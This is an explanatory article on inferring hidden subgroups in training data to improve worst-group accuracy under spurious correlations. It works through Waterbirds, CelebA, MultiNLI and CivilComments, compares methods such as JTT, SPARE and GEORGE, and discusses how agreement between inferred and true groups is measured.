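# Agreement between inferred and true groups, and its link to worst-group accuracy

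## What are true groups, inferred groups and worst-group accuracy?

In machine learning, group inference means guessing which subgroup each training example belongs to when the training set has no subgroup labels. Researchers then retrain the classifier using these guesses, aiming to raise its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst. A few benchmark datasets record the true subgroups, so researchers can check how closely the guesses match them and whether a closer match leads to higher accuracy on the worst subgroup.

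Misleading patterns in training data make this necessary. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes pneumonia-recognition networks that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease. Such a network can score well as long as the tokens remain correlated with the disease, but it fails on patients who don't fit that pattern.

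### The four groups of Waterbirds

The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). A classifier has to predict the label, which is whether the bird is a waterbird (a seabird such as the albatross, or waterfowl such as the mallard) or a landbird (any other bird). The background is the spurious attribute, a property that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Sagawa and colleagues put 95 percent of the waterbirds on water and 95 percent of the landbirds on land.

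A group consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Two bird types and two backgrounds give four groups. The paper that introduced the dataset gives the total, 4,795 training images, and the size of the smallest group, 56. The other three counts appear in *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, and they fit the total and the 95 percent rule. The last column below shows the test accuracies that Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues measured in *Just Train Twice* (2021) for a network with ordinary training.

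| Group | Training images | Share of training data | Test accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups. They are small because their pairing of label and attribute is unusual. A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95 percent) right, but every minority image wrong.

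The worst group is the one on which a standard model has its lowest accuracy, here waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is a model's test accuracy on whichever group it handles worst. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for the input, $y$ for the label, $a$ for the spurious attribute, $g = (y, a)$ for a group and $\mathcal{G}$ for the set of all groups. Then

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid g\right].$$

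Many papers instead use the worst-group error, which is the largest error rate over the groups and equals one minus the worst-group accuracy. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) gives the formula for the error but calls it accuracy, so it is worth checking whether a reported number is an error or an accuracy.

Average accuracy hides nearly all of this. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data, which gives an average of 97.3 percent for the four accuracies in the table. Weighting the groups equally gives about 85 percent. Unlike the training set, the validation and test sets have half of each bird type on land and half on water, because a test set with the training proportions would hold too few minority images for a reliable measurement. Sagawa and colleagues could arrange this only because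 they were making the images themselves. The dataset is still in use, and *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) works with the same 4,795 training images.

### Four other benchmarks

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The label is hair colour (blond or not), and the spurious attribute is gender, recorded as male or female. Of its 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men, the smallest of the four groups.

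MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence, which often goes with contradiction. Combining the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word gives six groups. The training set has 206,175 pairs, and the smallest group has 1,521.

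Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) uses a version in which the classifier separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour agrees with the label for 80 or 90 percent of the training images but only 10 percent of the test images. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) uses another version, with ten classes and a dominant colour for each digit.

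CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The training set that Creager and colleagues use has 269,038 comments. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. Researchers usually evaluate models on 16 groups, one for each pairing of eight identities with the two labels. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

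In Waterbirds, the smallest group is also the worst group, and models do badly on both minority groups. In MultiNLI, by contrast, the smallest group is entailment with a negation word, but Liu and colleagues found the lowest accuracy on neutral pairs with a negation word (67.9 percent, against 80.4 percent for the smallest group). In CelebA, non-blond women and blond men both break the usual pairing of hair color and gender. But non-blond women are far more numerous, and a standard model classifies 95.1 percent of them correctly, compared with 47.2 percent of blond men. The minority, smallest and worst groups can therefore differ, and a method that finds one has not necessarily found the others.

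### Training with the true groups

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over all $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\text{average loss} = \frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n},$$

where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The 56 waterbirds on land supply 56 of the 4,795 terms, so a network can reach a low average while it fails on them.

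The worst-group accuracy of ERM depends a good deal on the training settings. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0 percent when they trained a standard network until it fitted the training data, and 6.7 percent when they stopped after one pass through the data. Liu and colleagues got the 72.6 percent in the table by choosing their settings to improve worst-group accuracy. A reported improvement over ERM therefore means little unless the reader knows how the ERM baseline was trained and its settings chosen.

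Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average over examples with a maximum over groups. Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss over the training examples of group $g$. Group DRO then looks for the parameters that minimise

$$\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} L_g(\theta).$$

The algorithm keeps one weight per group. At each step it raises the weight of groups with high loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and updates the network on each example in proportion to the weight of the example's group. It therefore needs a group label for every training example. Researchers call these labels oracle group labels when they come from the benchmark's annotations, and Liu and colleagues treat the result of training with them as an upper limit for methods that lack them.

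Correct group labels do not guarantee high worst-group accuracy, though. When Sagawa and colleagues first ran group DRO on CelebA with the usual settings, its worst-group accuracy was 41.1 percent, the same as with standard training. Both networks had fitted nearly every training image, so group DRO had almost no loss left to reduce in any group, and the poor performance appeared only on new images. With a much stronger penalty on large network weights, which prevents a perfect fit, worst-group accuracy was 86.7 percent for group DRO and 37.8 percent for standard training.

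How training uses the group labels also matters. Equal sampling, a simpler method than group DRO, draws examples from every group equally often. After a search over settings, Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 63.7 percent for standard training, 88.0 for equal sampling and 91.4 for group DRO. On MultiNLI the figures were 66.4, 64.8 and 77.7, so equal sampling did slightly worse than standard training, which ignores the groups, even though the group labels were correct.

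### Training with inferred groups

Group labels take a lot of work to collect. For CivilComments, someone has to mark every identity that each comment mentions. Two-stage methods therefore infer the groups first, then train with the inferred groups in place of the true ones. An inferred group is a set of training examples that a method treats as a group without having seen group labels for them.

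Just Train Twice (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, infers by misclassification. It trains a standard network briefly and collects the training examples that this network gets wrong, the error set $E$. The second stage trains a new network on everything, but counts each example in $E$ several times over:

$$\text{weighted loss} = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(\theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(\theta).$$

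The number $\lambda$ is the upweight factor. At $\lambda = 1$ the formula reduces to standard training, and Liu and colleagues chose 100 for Waterbirds. The first training run has to be weak, because a network that fits all its training data makes no errors and leaves $E$ empty. Errors early in training are informative. After one pass through Waterbirds, the standard network of Sagawa and colleagues correctly classified only 7.1 percent of the training images in its worst group.

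Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), by Creager and colleagues, also begins with a standard network. It then searches for the two-way split of the training data that most violates invariance, meaning the split where the mix of labels among examples with the same internal features differs most between the two parts. EIIL passes these parts to a second-stage method such as group DRO.

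SPARE, by Yang and colleagues, clusters the network's outputs during the first few passes through the data. In the second stage, it samples examples from small clusters more often.

GEORGE trains a standard network to the end, clusters the features it has learned, and runs group DRO on the clusters.

GIC, by Han and Zou, compares the training data with a second dataset that has different group proportions. It trains a classifier to predict the spurious attribute itself. The classifier's predictions should be closely associated with the label in the training data but relate to it differently in the comparison data. The comparison data don't need labels and can even be resampled unevenly from the training set.

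JTT, EIIL and SPARE all rely on the standard network learning the spurious attribute before it learns much else. Yang and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple two-layer network. Early in training, the network's association between a spurious feature and a class grows almost in proportion to the number of examples of that class with the feature, minus the number of examples of the other class with it. That difference is large for land backgrounds in Waterbirds (3,498 minus 56), so the background soon dominates the output, and the few images that break the pattern can be distinguished from the rest. The proof requires the spurious feature to be strong enough to stand out from the noise, and experiments are needed to show whether deep networks trained on real photographs behave the same way.

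The methods infer different kinds of groups. JTT separates one set of suspected minority-group examples from the rest. GIC estimates all the annotated groups by pairing each known label with a predicted attribute. EIIL divides the data into two parts. Creager and colleagues show that if the first network relies only on the spurious attribute, the most extreme split puts all examples whose attribute and label agree in one part and all those whose attribute and label disagree in the other. On Waterbirds, this split would put both minority groups in the same part, so even a perfect result would not reproduce the four annotated groups.

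Researchers can check inferred groups because these benchmarks also provide the true ones. When researchers make images by pasting birds onto backgrounds or coloring digits, they know each image's spurious attribute. CelebA lists gender among its attributes, a word search identifies the attribute in MultiNLI, and CivilComments has identity annotations. Researchers withhold these labels from training and use them afterwards to check the inferred groups, although they commonly use labels on a smaller validation set to choose settings. Liu and colleagues used the training set's group labels only to see what the error set contained, and Creager and colleagues used them to plot which groups fell into each inferred part. Researchers can also compute, for instance, precision, the share of an inferred set that belongs to the target group, and recall, the share of the target group that the inferred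 set includes.

Worst-group accuracy can rise a lot even when the inferred groups match the true ones poorly, and it can stay low when they match well. Han and Zou designed GIC on the reasonable expectation that the worst group would gain most when the match is best.

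## How is agreement between inferred and true groups measured?

To measure agreement, researchers compare two ways of sorting the same training examples: the benchmark's annotated groups and the groups that a method inferred. The comparison is simplest for a method like JTT, which infers a single set. Write $E$ for that set, $T$ for the target (the true group or groups that the set should contain) and $n$ for the number of training examples. Vertical bars count the examples in a set, and $E \cap T$ is the part of $E$ that belongs to the target. Then

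$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap T|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap T|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{base rate} = \frac{|T|}{n}.$$

The base rate is the target's share of the training data. It is also the average precision of a set drawn at random, so it is the number to hold a precision figure against. Two more scores combine these quantities:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad \text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{base rate}}.$$

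An enrichment of 1 means the set is no better than a random draw, and an enrichment of 10 means the target is ten times as common in the set as in the training data.

A useless set can score well on any one of precision, recall and enrichment. If $E$ is the whole training set, recall is 100 percent. If $E$ is a single waterbird on land, precision is 100 percent and enrichment is at its maximum, but recall is below 2 percent. $F_1$ is high only when precision and recall are both high. It gives them equal weight, but a missed minority image and a wrongly included majority image may not do equal damage in training.

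### What the Waterbirds error set contains

Liu and colleagues report that JTT's error set on Waterbirds contains 87.5 percent of the worst group (waterbirds on land), and that this group makes up 19.1 percent of the set against 1.2 percent of the training data. They also give an enrichment for each of the four groups. The counts below are reconstructed from these rates and the known group sizes, and are not published figures.

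A recall of 87.5 percent means 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. If 49 images are 19.1 percent of the set, the set has 256 or 257 images. The published enrichment of 15.92 is exactly 19.1 divided by 1.2, so Liu and colleagues seem to have divided percentages that they had already rounded. Only one set of counts reproduces all their figures under that rounding:

| Group | Training images | In error set (reconstructed) | Share of error set | Published enrichment |
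|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 19.1% | 15.92 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 26.5% | 6.97 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 52.9% | 2.40 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 1.6% | 0.02 |
| All | 4,795 | 257 | 100% | |

(Anyone who treats the enrichments as exact gets 69 landbirds on water, and then the total is off by one.)

Waterbirds on water, a majority group, make up more than half of the error set. Liu and colleagues suspect class imbalance is the reason. Waterbirds are only 23 percent of the training data, so a briefly trained network tends to misclassify them whatever the background.

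### Why 19 percent is a high precision

The error set's precision of 19 percent is close to the highest possible for a set of its size. The worst group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images, so no set of 257 could have a precision above 21.8 percent. The error set includes 49 of those 56 images, while 257 images drawn at random would include about three.

Small base rates can also make a method look better than it is. One metric that Yang and colleagues report is the fraction of majority examples that each method wrongly infers to be minority. For the reconstructed error set, this is only 140 of 4,555 majority images, or 3.1 percent. But those 140 outnumber the 117 minority images in the set, because there are 19 times as many majority images as minority images overall.

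Enrichment corrects for the base rate, but its maximum still depends on it. A set made up entirely of the target has an enrichment of one divided by the base rate, which is about 86 for waterbirds on land and 1.4 for landbirds on land. An enrichment of 2 is therefore modest for a rare group and impossible for a group that covers most of the data.

Base rates are best computed from counts. Han and Zou list the correct Waterbirds counts but report the shares of waterbirds on land and on water as 0.10 and 0.13, when those counts give 0.01 and 0.22. Using 0.10 as the base rate would lower the error set's enrichment for the worst group from 16 to less than 2.

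### The choice of target

The same 257 images get quite different scores depending on what they should have contained. The figures below come from the reconstructed counts, without intermediate rounding.

| Target | Base rate | Precision | Recall | F1 | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% | 31.3% | 16.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 26.5% | 37.0% | 30.8% | 6.9 |
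| Both minority groups | 5.0% | 45.5% | 48.8% | 47.1% | 9.1 |

Widening the target from the worst group to both minority groups more than doubles precision and nearly halves recall. $F_1$ rises but enrichment falls, so the error set fits the wider target better by $F_1$ and the worst group better by enrichment.

Published figures use both targets. Liu and colleagues score the error set against the worst group alone, while Han and Zou define precision and recall for the minority groups, so their numbers can't be compared directly. On Waterbirds, the recall of JTT's error set is 87.5 percent when measured against the worst group, but 49 percent when measured against both minority groups. The 49 percent figure is the closer comparison for Han and Zou's method, GIC, whose recall they describe as consistently above 60 percent.

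Han and Zou's definition also doesn't specify whether they pool the two minority groups or average their recalls. For the error set, averaging gives a recall of 62.2 percent. Pooling gives a lower recall, 48.8 percent, because landbirds on water are the larger group and the set misses most of them.

Which group counts as the worst can also change between training runs. Under standard training, the two minority groups of Waterbirds differed by only 0.7 points in test accuracy. If a different run had reversed their order, the same error set would have had a worst-group recall of 37.0 percent instead of 87.5 percent.

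### Precision within a class

All the figures so far treat the error set as one pool. Splitting it by label changes the picture:

| Class | Images in error set | Of these, minority | Precision within class | Recall | Enrichment within class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 185 | 49 | 26.5% | 87.5% | 5.3 |
| Landbirds | 72 | 68 | 94.4% | 37.0% | 18.9 |

The pooled precision of 45.5 percent is not representative of either class. Among landbirds, almost all images in the error set are target images, but the set misses nearly two thirds of the target. Among waterbirds, the set includes nearly all of the target images, but also almost three times as many non-target images.

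The enrichments also change places. Across the whole training set, waterbirds on land are the more enriched group (16.3 against 6.9), but within their own classes landbirds on water are (18.9 against 5.3). Both are correct, because a group's overall enrichment is a product:

$$\text{enrichment of group} = \text{enrichment of its class} \times \text{enrichment within the class}.$$

Waterbirds overall are 3.1 times as common in the error set as in the training data, and multiplying this by 5.3 gives roughly the 16.3 for waterbirds on land. Part of that high figure therefore reflects the network's trouble with waterbirds in general, regardless of background.

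Whether to measure agreement within each class or across all classes depends on the method. SPARE clusters each class separately, so within-class figures suit it. JTT upweights its whole error set regardless of class, so the overall figures describe what its second stage trains on.

### Scores for a full partition

Clustering methods assign every training example to a group, so the scores have to cover all the groups at once. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (Roburin, Corbière and colleagues, 2022) presents one such method, GramClust. It clusters training images by visual style and then combines each cluster with each class label, so two clusters and two classes give four inferred groups.

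The clusters come without names. Nothing marks cluster 1 as "land", so someone has to pair the inferred groups with the true ones before counting mistakes. The usual choice is the one-to-one pairing with the largest total overlap, which a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds. Cluster purity after matching is the share of examples that fall in the true group paired with their inferred group. If $C_1, \dots, C_K$ are the inferred groups and $G_{\pi(k)}$ is the true group that pairing $\pi$ assigns to $C_k$, then

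$$\text{matched purity} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{K} |C_k \cap G_{\pi(k)}|.$$

Crossing JTT's error set with the class labels also gives four inferred groups, so the same example still works:

| Inferred group | True minority images | True majority images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds in the error set | 49 | 136 |
| Waterbirds outside it | 7 | 921 |
| Landbirds in the error set | 68 | 4 |
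| Landbirds outside it | 116 | 3,494 |

The best pairing matches 49 + 921 + 68 + 3,494 = 4,532 images, a purity of 94.5 percent. Sorting the images by label alone, without inferring any groups, matches 4,555 images, or 95.0 percent, when all waterbirds are paired with waterbirds on water and all landbirds with landbirds on land. This partition finds neither minority group, yet its purity is higher than that of the partition that finds half of the minority images, because the two minority groups together make up only 5 percent of the data.

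A looser form of purity lets several inferred groups count towards the same true group. It is 96.3 percent here, and would be 100 percent for any method that puts each image in its own group.

Reporting the recall of each true group separately avoids the problem with large groups. Yang and colleagues use a similar measure to choose how long to train before clustering. They pick the point where the lowest recall of any validation group is highest. The lowest recall is 37.0 percent for the error set (landbirds on water) and zero for sorting by label alone.

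The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, needs no pairing. It looks at pairs of examples and asks whether the two partitions agree about which pairs belong together. Let $N = n(n-1)/2$ be the number of all pairs, $A$ the number that share a true group, $B$ the number that share an inferred group and $P$ the number that share both. Random partitions with the same group sizes would have $AB/N$ pairs of the last kind on average. The index subtracts this chance level and rescales:

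$$\text{ARI} = \frac{P - AB/N}{(A+B)/2 - AB/N}.$$

Identical partitions score 1, and random ones score about 0. For the four inferred groups in the table, $N$ is 11.49 million, $A$ is 6.69 million, $B$ is 6.96 million and $P$ is 6.55 million, which gives an ARI of 0.90. Sorting by label alone gives 0.87. The correction for chance does not help much here because the label is known in advance and correctly determines, for most pairs, whether the two examples share a group. Measuring how well a method separates the backgrounds requires computing the index within each class, where sorting by label scores exactly zero. There, the error set scores 0.30 among waterbirds and 0.50 among landbirds.

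An ARI therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the label counts towards it. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) uses the index to compare ways of describing images before clustering them. Its method, GraSP, describes each image by its gradient, the change in the model's parameters that would reduce the loss on that image fastest. On Waterbirds, clustering ordinary image features with the k-means algorithm gives an ARI of 0.39, and clustering gradients gives 0.72. Both are below the 0.87 that the label alone gives. But Zeng and colleagues cluster each class separately, and another of their clusterings of image features has an ARI of 0.0000, which would be hard to get if the label counted. Their figures are therefore probably more comparable to the 0.30 and 0.50 than to the 0.90.

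Neither matched purity nor the ARI shows which groups the mistakes fall on, and neither shows what the inferred groups are based on. Cramér's V addresses the second gap by measuring how strongly the inferred groups go with a single attribute. From a table that crosses the two, take the chi-squared statistic $\chi^2$, which sums (observed count − expected count)² / expected count over all cells, where the expected counts are those for unrelated variables. Then

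$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,(m-1)}},$$

where $m$ is the smaller of the number of inferred groups and the number of attribute values. $V$ is 0 when there is no association and 1 when it is perfect. Membership of the Waterbirds error set has a $V$ of 0.27 with the label, 0.29 with the background and 0.44 with minority status.

Yang and colleagues compute $V$ between inferred groups and the attributes recorded in CelebA. The groups from JTT and EIIL are associated mainly with blond hair, the class label, and those from SPARE mainly with gender, the spurious attribute. The paper takes this as evidence that SPARE separates the groups better.

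For a method that returns a single set, whether a higher $V$ with hair colour than with gender is a bad sign depends on which groups the set is meant to capture. Given CelebA's group counts, a set of exactly the two minority groups, blond men and non-blond women, would have a $V$ of 0.73 with gender and 0.33 with hair colour, so a closer tie to hair colour is a bad sign for that target. But a set of exactly the blond men, who are the worst group, would have a $V$ of 0.11 with gender and 0.22 with hair colour. Perfect recovery of the worst group would therefore produce the pattern that Yang and colleagues count against JTT. $V$ has to be compared with the value that a perfect answer would get, which depends on the target and the group sizes.

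### Methods that do not produce a fixed set

All of these measures apply to a fixed set of inferred groups, but some methods choose new examples to emphasise as training goes on. A single precision or recall figure for such a method describes only one moment of training. For example, CVaR (conditional value at risk) DRO, which Liu and colleagues compare with JTT, concentrates at every step on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss, so they had to score its set repeatedly during training. On Waterbirds, where the best fraction was a fifth of the data, the set's recall of the worst group sometimes fell to 20 percent, while the recall of JTT's fixed set stayed near 90 percent. They put the precision of CVaR DRO's set between 1 and 10 percent. The upper figure is puzzling, because a fifth of the training data is 959 images, and the 56 waterbirds on land could be at most 5.8 percent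 of them.

Other methods have no set at all. Learning from Failure (LfF), which Liu and colleagues also use as a comparison, trains two networks side by side. A modified loss pushes the first one towards easy examples. If the two networks give the correct label of example $i$ the probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$, the second network trains on that example with weight

$$w_i = \frac{\log p_i}{\log p_i + \log q_i}.$$

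The weight is near 1 when the first network does much worse than the second. With $p_i = 0.1$ and $q_i = 0.6$ it is 0.82, and with $p_i = 0.99$ and $q_i = 0.9$ it is 0.09. Computing precision would require choosing a cut-off and treating every example above it as the inferred set. The precision would depend on the cut-off, and an example just above it would count as much as one with a weight near 1, although the two affect training very differently.

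Shares of weight are a better fit than shares of examples. The natural replacement for precision is the target's share of the total weight,

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in T} w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i},$$

which equals ordinary precision when every weight is 0 or 1. It also applies to JTT's second stage, where it yields the effective composition of the training data.

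## How well do methods recover the minority groups?

JTT's error set on Waterbirds contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, along with about 200 other images. Liu and colleagues also give worst-group recall and precision for three more benchmarks, with a similar result. The error set contains most of the worst group but consists largely of other images.

| Dataset | Worst group | Recall | Precision | Base rate | Highest possible precision | Error set's share of training data |
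|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | 21.8% | 5% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | 9.9% | 9% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with a negation word | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 30% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention Christians | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 8.0% | 11% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published figures in the others. The maximum precision, which a set of the same size would reach if it contained the whole worst group, is the published precision divided by the recall. The error set's share of the training data is the base rate divided by that maximum.

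On every dataset except MultiNLI, precision is low but close to the maximum possible given the size of the error set. It is low because the first network makes many more mistakes than there are examples in the worst group.

### What else the error sets contain

On CelebA, JTT trains its first network for only one pass over the training data. The network then misclassifies about 14,000 images (the error set), of which about 1,300 show blond men. The last column below gives the share of each group that is in the error set, calculated from the enrichment that Liu and colleagues report for that group.

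| Group | Training images | Published enrichment | Share of group in error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 1,387 | 10.44 | 95% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 5.42 | 47% |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 0.32 | 3% |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

Blond women make up about three quarters of the error set, even though they follow the usual pairing of hair colour and gender. Liu and colleagues suspect that label imbalance is the cause, as they do for waterbirds on water. Only 15 percent of the training images show blond hair, so a network trained for one epoch can do well by favouring the label "not blond".

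Hair colour also explains most of the high enrichment of blond men in the error set. Blond people of either gender are 5.7 times as common there as in the training data. Men make up 11 percent of the blond people in the error set and 5.7 percent of those in the training data, an enrichment of only 1.9.

The two non-blond rows were probably swapped in the published table. As printed, the error set includes a much larger share of non-blond men than of non-blond women, yet the standard network makes more test mistakes on the women (4.9 percent against 0.7 percent). In either order, the error set's recall is 94.7 percent for the worst group but under 5 percent for the two minority groups combined, because nearly all of their 73,016 images show non-blond women. The low combined recall is less of a problem than it seems, since a standard model already classifies nearly all non-blond women correctly.

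On CivilComments, whether a comment enters JTT's error set seems to depend almost entirely on its label. For each of the eight identities, toxic comments are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, while non-toxic comments are at most 0.09 times as common. The error set therefore contains about 96 percent of the toxic comments in every identity group and 1 percent or less of the non-toxic ones. A first network that classified nearly every comment as non-toxic would produce the same figures without using the identities, so the recall of 96.9 percent is weak evidence that JTT has identified the spurious attribute.

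The error set misses nearly all non-toxic comments that mention an identity, even though these comments break the usual pairing of identity mentions with toxicity and some are hard for a standard model. Liu and colleagues report a test accuracy of 74.6 percent for both toxic and non-toxic comments that mention Black people, but enrichment is 8.53 for the toxic group and 0.07 for the non-toxic group. They point out that enrichment mostly rises as test accuracy falls across the other datasets, but that pattern doesn't hold here.

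Recovery is weakest on MultiNLI. JTT's error set has a recall of 67.1 percent, but it contains about 30 percent of all sentence pairs, so a random draw of the same size would have a recall of about 30 percent. Neutral pairs with a negation word have an enrichment of 2.2, the highest of the six groups. Entailment pairs with a negation word, the smallest group, also break the usual pairing of negation with contradiction, but their enrichment is 1.14, hardly better than chance. Contradictions with a negation word have an enrichment of only 0.19, which suggests that the first network does use negation words. However, it makes so many other mistakes that the ones due to negation words are hard to distinguish.

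### Hair colour or gender?

The CelebA counts also matter for interpreting the Cramér's V comparison by Yang and colleagues, in which the groups inferred by JTT and EIIL are associated mainly with hair colour and those inferred by SPARE mainly with gender. For JTT, this pattern alone is weak evidence of how well the method recovers the minority group, because a set containing all the blond men and no one else would also be associated mainly with hair colour.

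The size of the association is more informative. The reconstructed error set has a $V$ of 0.61 with hair colour and between 0.12 and 0.20 with gender, depending on the correct order of the non-blond rows. A set of exactly the blond men would have a $V$ of 0.22 with hair colour and 0.11 with gender. JTT's association with hair colour is therefore almost three times what perfect recovery of the worst group would give, and the excess comes from the blond women. If the JTT run of Yang and colleagues resembled the original one, their criticism holds even for the target that suits JTT best.

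SPARE's closer tie to gender is consistent with its minority set containing both minority groups. It also fits how SPARE forms groups. SPARE never compares blond with non-blond images at that step, so a shortage of blond images can't cause it to place blond women in the minority.

### Clustering outputs and features

On the benchmarks, SPARE runs k-means on the network's outputs for each class after one or two passes through the data. On CelebA, Yang and colleagues got better results by clustering the features just before the final layer, and they think the extra dimensions help on a more complex dataset.

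The number of clusters comes from the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means compact clusters that lie far apart. On Colored MNIST, every class scores above 0.97. The two classes score 0.89 and 0.76 on Waterbirds, and 0.92 and 0.76 on CelebA, so the clusters are less distinct in photographs than in coloured digits. The score doesn't use group labels, so it can't measure how well the clusters match the annotated groups.

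For benchmarks with known groups, Yang and colleagues count how many minority examples each method places in a majority group. SPARE makes fewer such mistakes than JTT or EIIL. They also tried it on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes with no annotated spurious attribute. After eight passes through the data, SPARE's clusters separated insects on green leaves from other insects, and many frogs were being mistaken for insects. Yang and colleagues then labelled the backgrounds of the insect and frog images by hand and measured how much of the minority each method had found:

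| Method | Minority recall on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|
| EIIL | 78.8% |
| JTT | 82.6% |
| GEORGE | 85.4% |
| SPARE | 92.8% |

The choice of target favours SPARE. Yang and colleagues found the green leaves by looking at SPARE's clusters, so an attribute that SPARE could not separate would never have become the target. However, they let the competing methods use the new labels for tuning, while they chose SPARE's timing by looking at the clusters. They also do not report precision, and recall is hard to judge without it.

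GEORGE also clusters, but only after the network has finished training. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) argue in *No Subclass Left Behind* that this should work because the network's predictions depend only on its features. If two subgroups of one class look the same in those features, clustering can't separate them, but the network must also be equally accurate on both. If the accuracies differ, the subgroups must differ in the features as well, and a larger accuracy gap means they are easier to separate.

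The argument doesn't guarantee that the subgroups form separate clusters. Two subgroups can overlap, leaving no gap for a clustering algorithm to detect, and still have quite different accuracies because they lie at different distances from the decision boundary.

Sohoni and colleagues also found that k-means and a related method based on Gaussian distributions often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. K-means minimises the total squared distance between points and their cluster centres, and splitting a large cluster can reduce this total more than isolating a small one. Rare subgroups with low accuracy often form such small clusters. GEORGE therefore splits each class into more clusters than the number with the best silhouette score, then discards those that look spurious. Without this last step, tiny accidental clusters would make the worst-group estimate too pessimistic and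 unstable.

Sohoni and colleagues report that the clusters often align closely with the true subgroups. They also test whether accuracy on the worst cluster can stand in for accuracy on the worst true subgroup when nobody has labelled the subgroups. Averaged over four image datasets, worst-cluster accuracy is less than half as far from worst-subgroup accuracy as overall accuracy is. If a model were 95 percent accurate overall and 75 percent accurate on its worst subgroup, overall accuracy would be off by 20 points, and worst-cluster accuracy, at that average ratio, would be off by less than 10.

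This result is useful for choosing between models without group labels, but it is only indirect evidence of recovery. A cluster can have nearly the same accuracy as the worst subgroup and still contain many images from outside that subgroup.

### How pure can an error set be?

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive how many of a network's mistakes should come from minority groups. Let $\rho$ be the share of the training data in which the spurious attribute agrees with the label. Suppose that the first network predicts whatever the attribute suggests, except on a small fraction $\epsilon$ of examples in every group. It then misclassifies a fraction $\epsilon$ of the majority and $1-\epsilon$ of the minority, so that

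$$\text{minority share of the error set} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, as in Waterbirds, and $\epsilon = 0.02$, minority images make up 72 percent of the error set. This share falls quickly as $\epsilon$ grows, because the majority is 19 times as large as the minority. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, it is down to half.

The same assumption implies that the error set contains $1-\epsilon$ of the minority, or 98 percent in the first case. On Waterbirds, JTT's error set has a precision of 45.5 percent and a recall of 48.8 percent for the two minority groups, both well below the predictions. No choice of $\epsilon$ fits both figures. The assumption of equal error rates fails because the first network misclassifies many waterbirds on any background but almost no landbirds on land.

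Garg and colleagues use a network's mistakes to build a neural classification tree (NCT). They train the network for one to three passes through the data, then split each class into an "easy" leaf for the images the network classified correctly and a "hard" leaf for the rest. They then train the network further to predict the leaf as well as the class, so it can also assign new images to groups.

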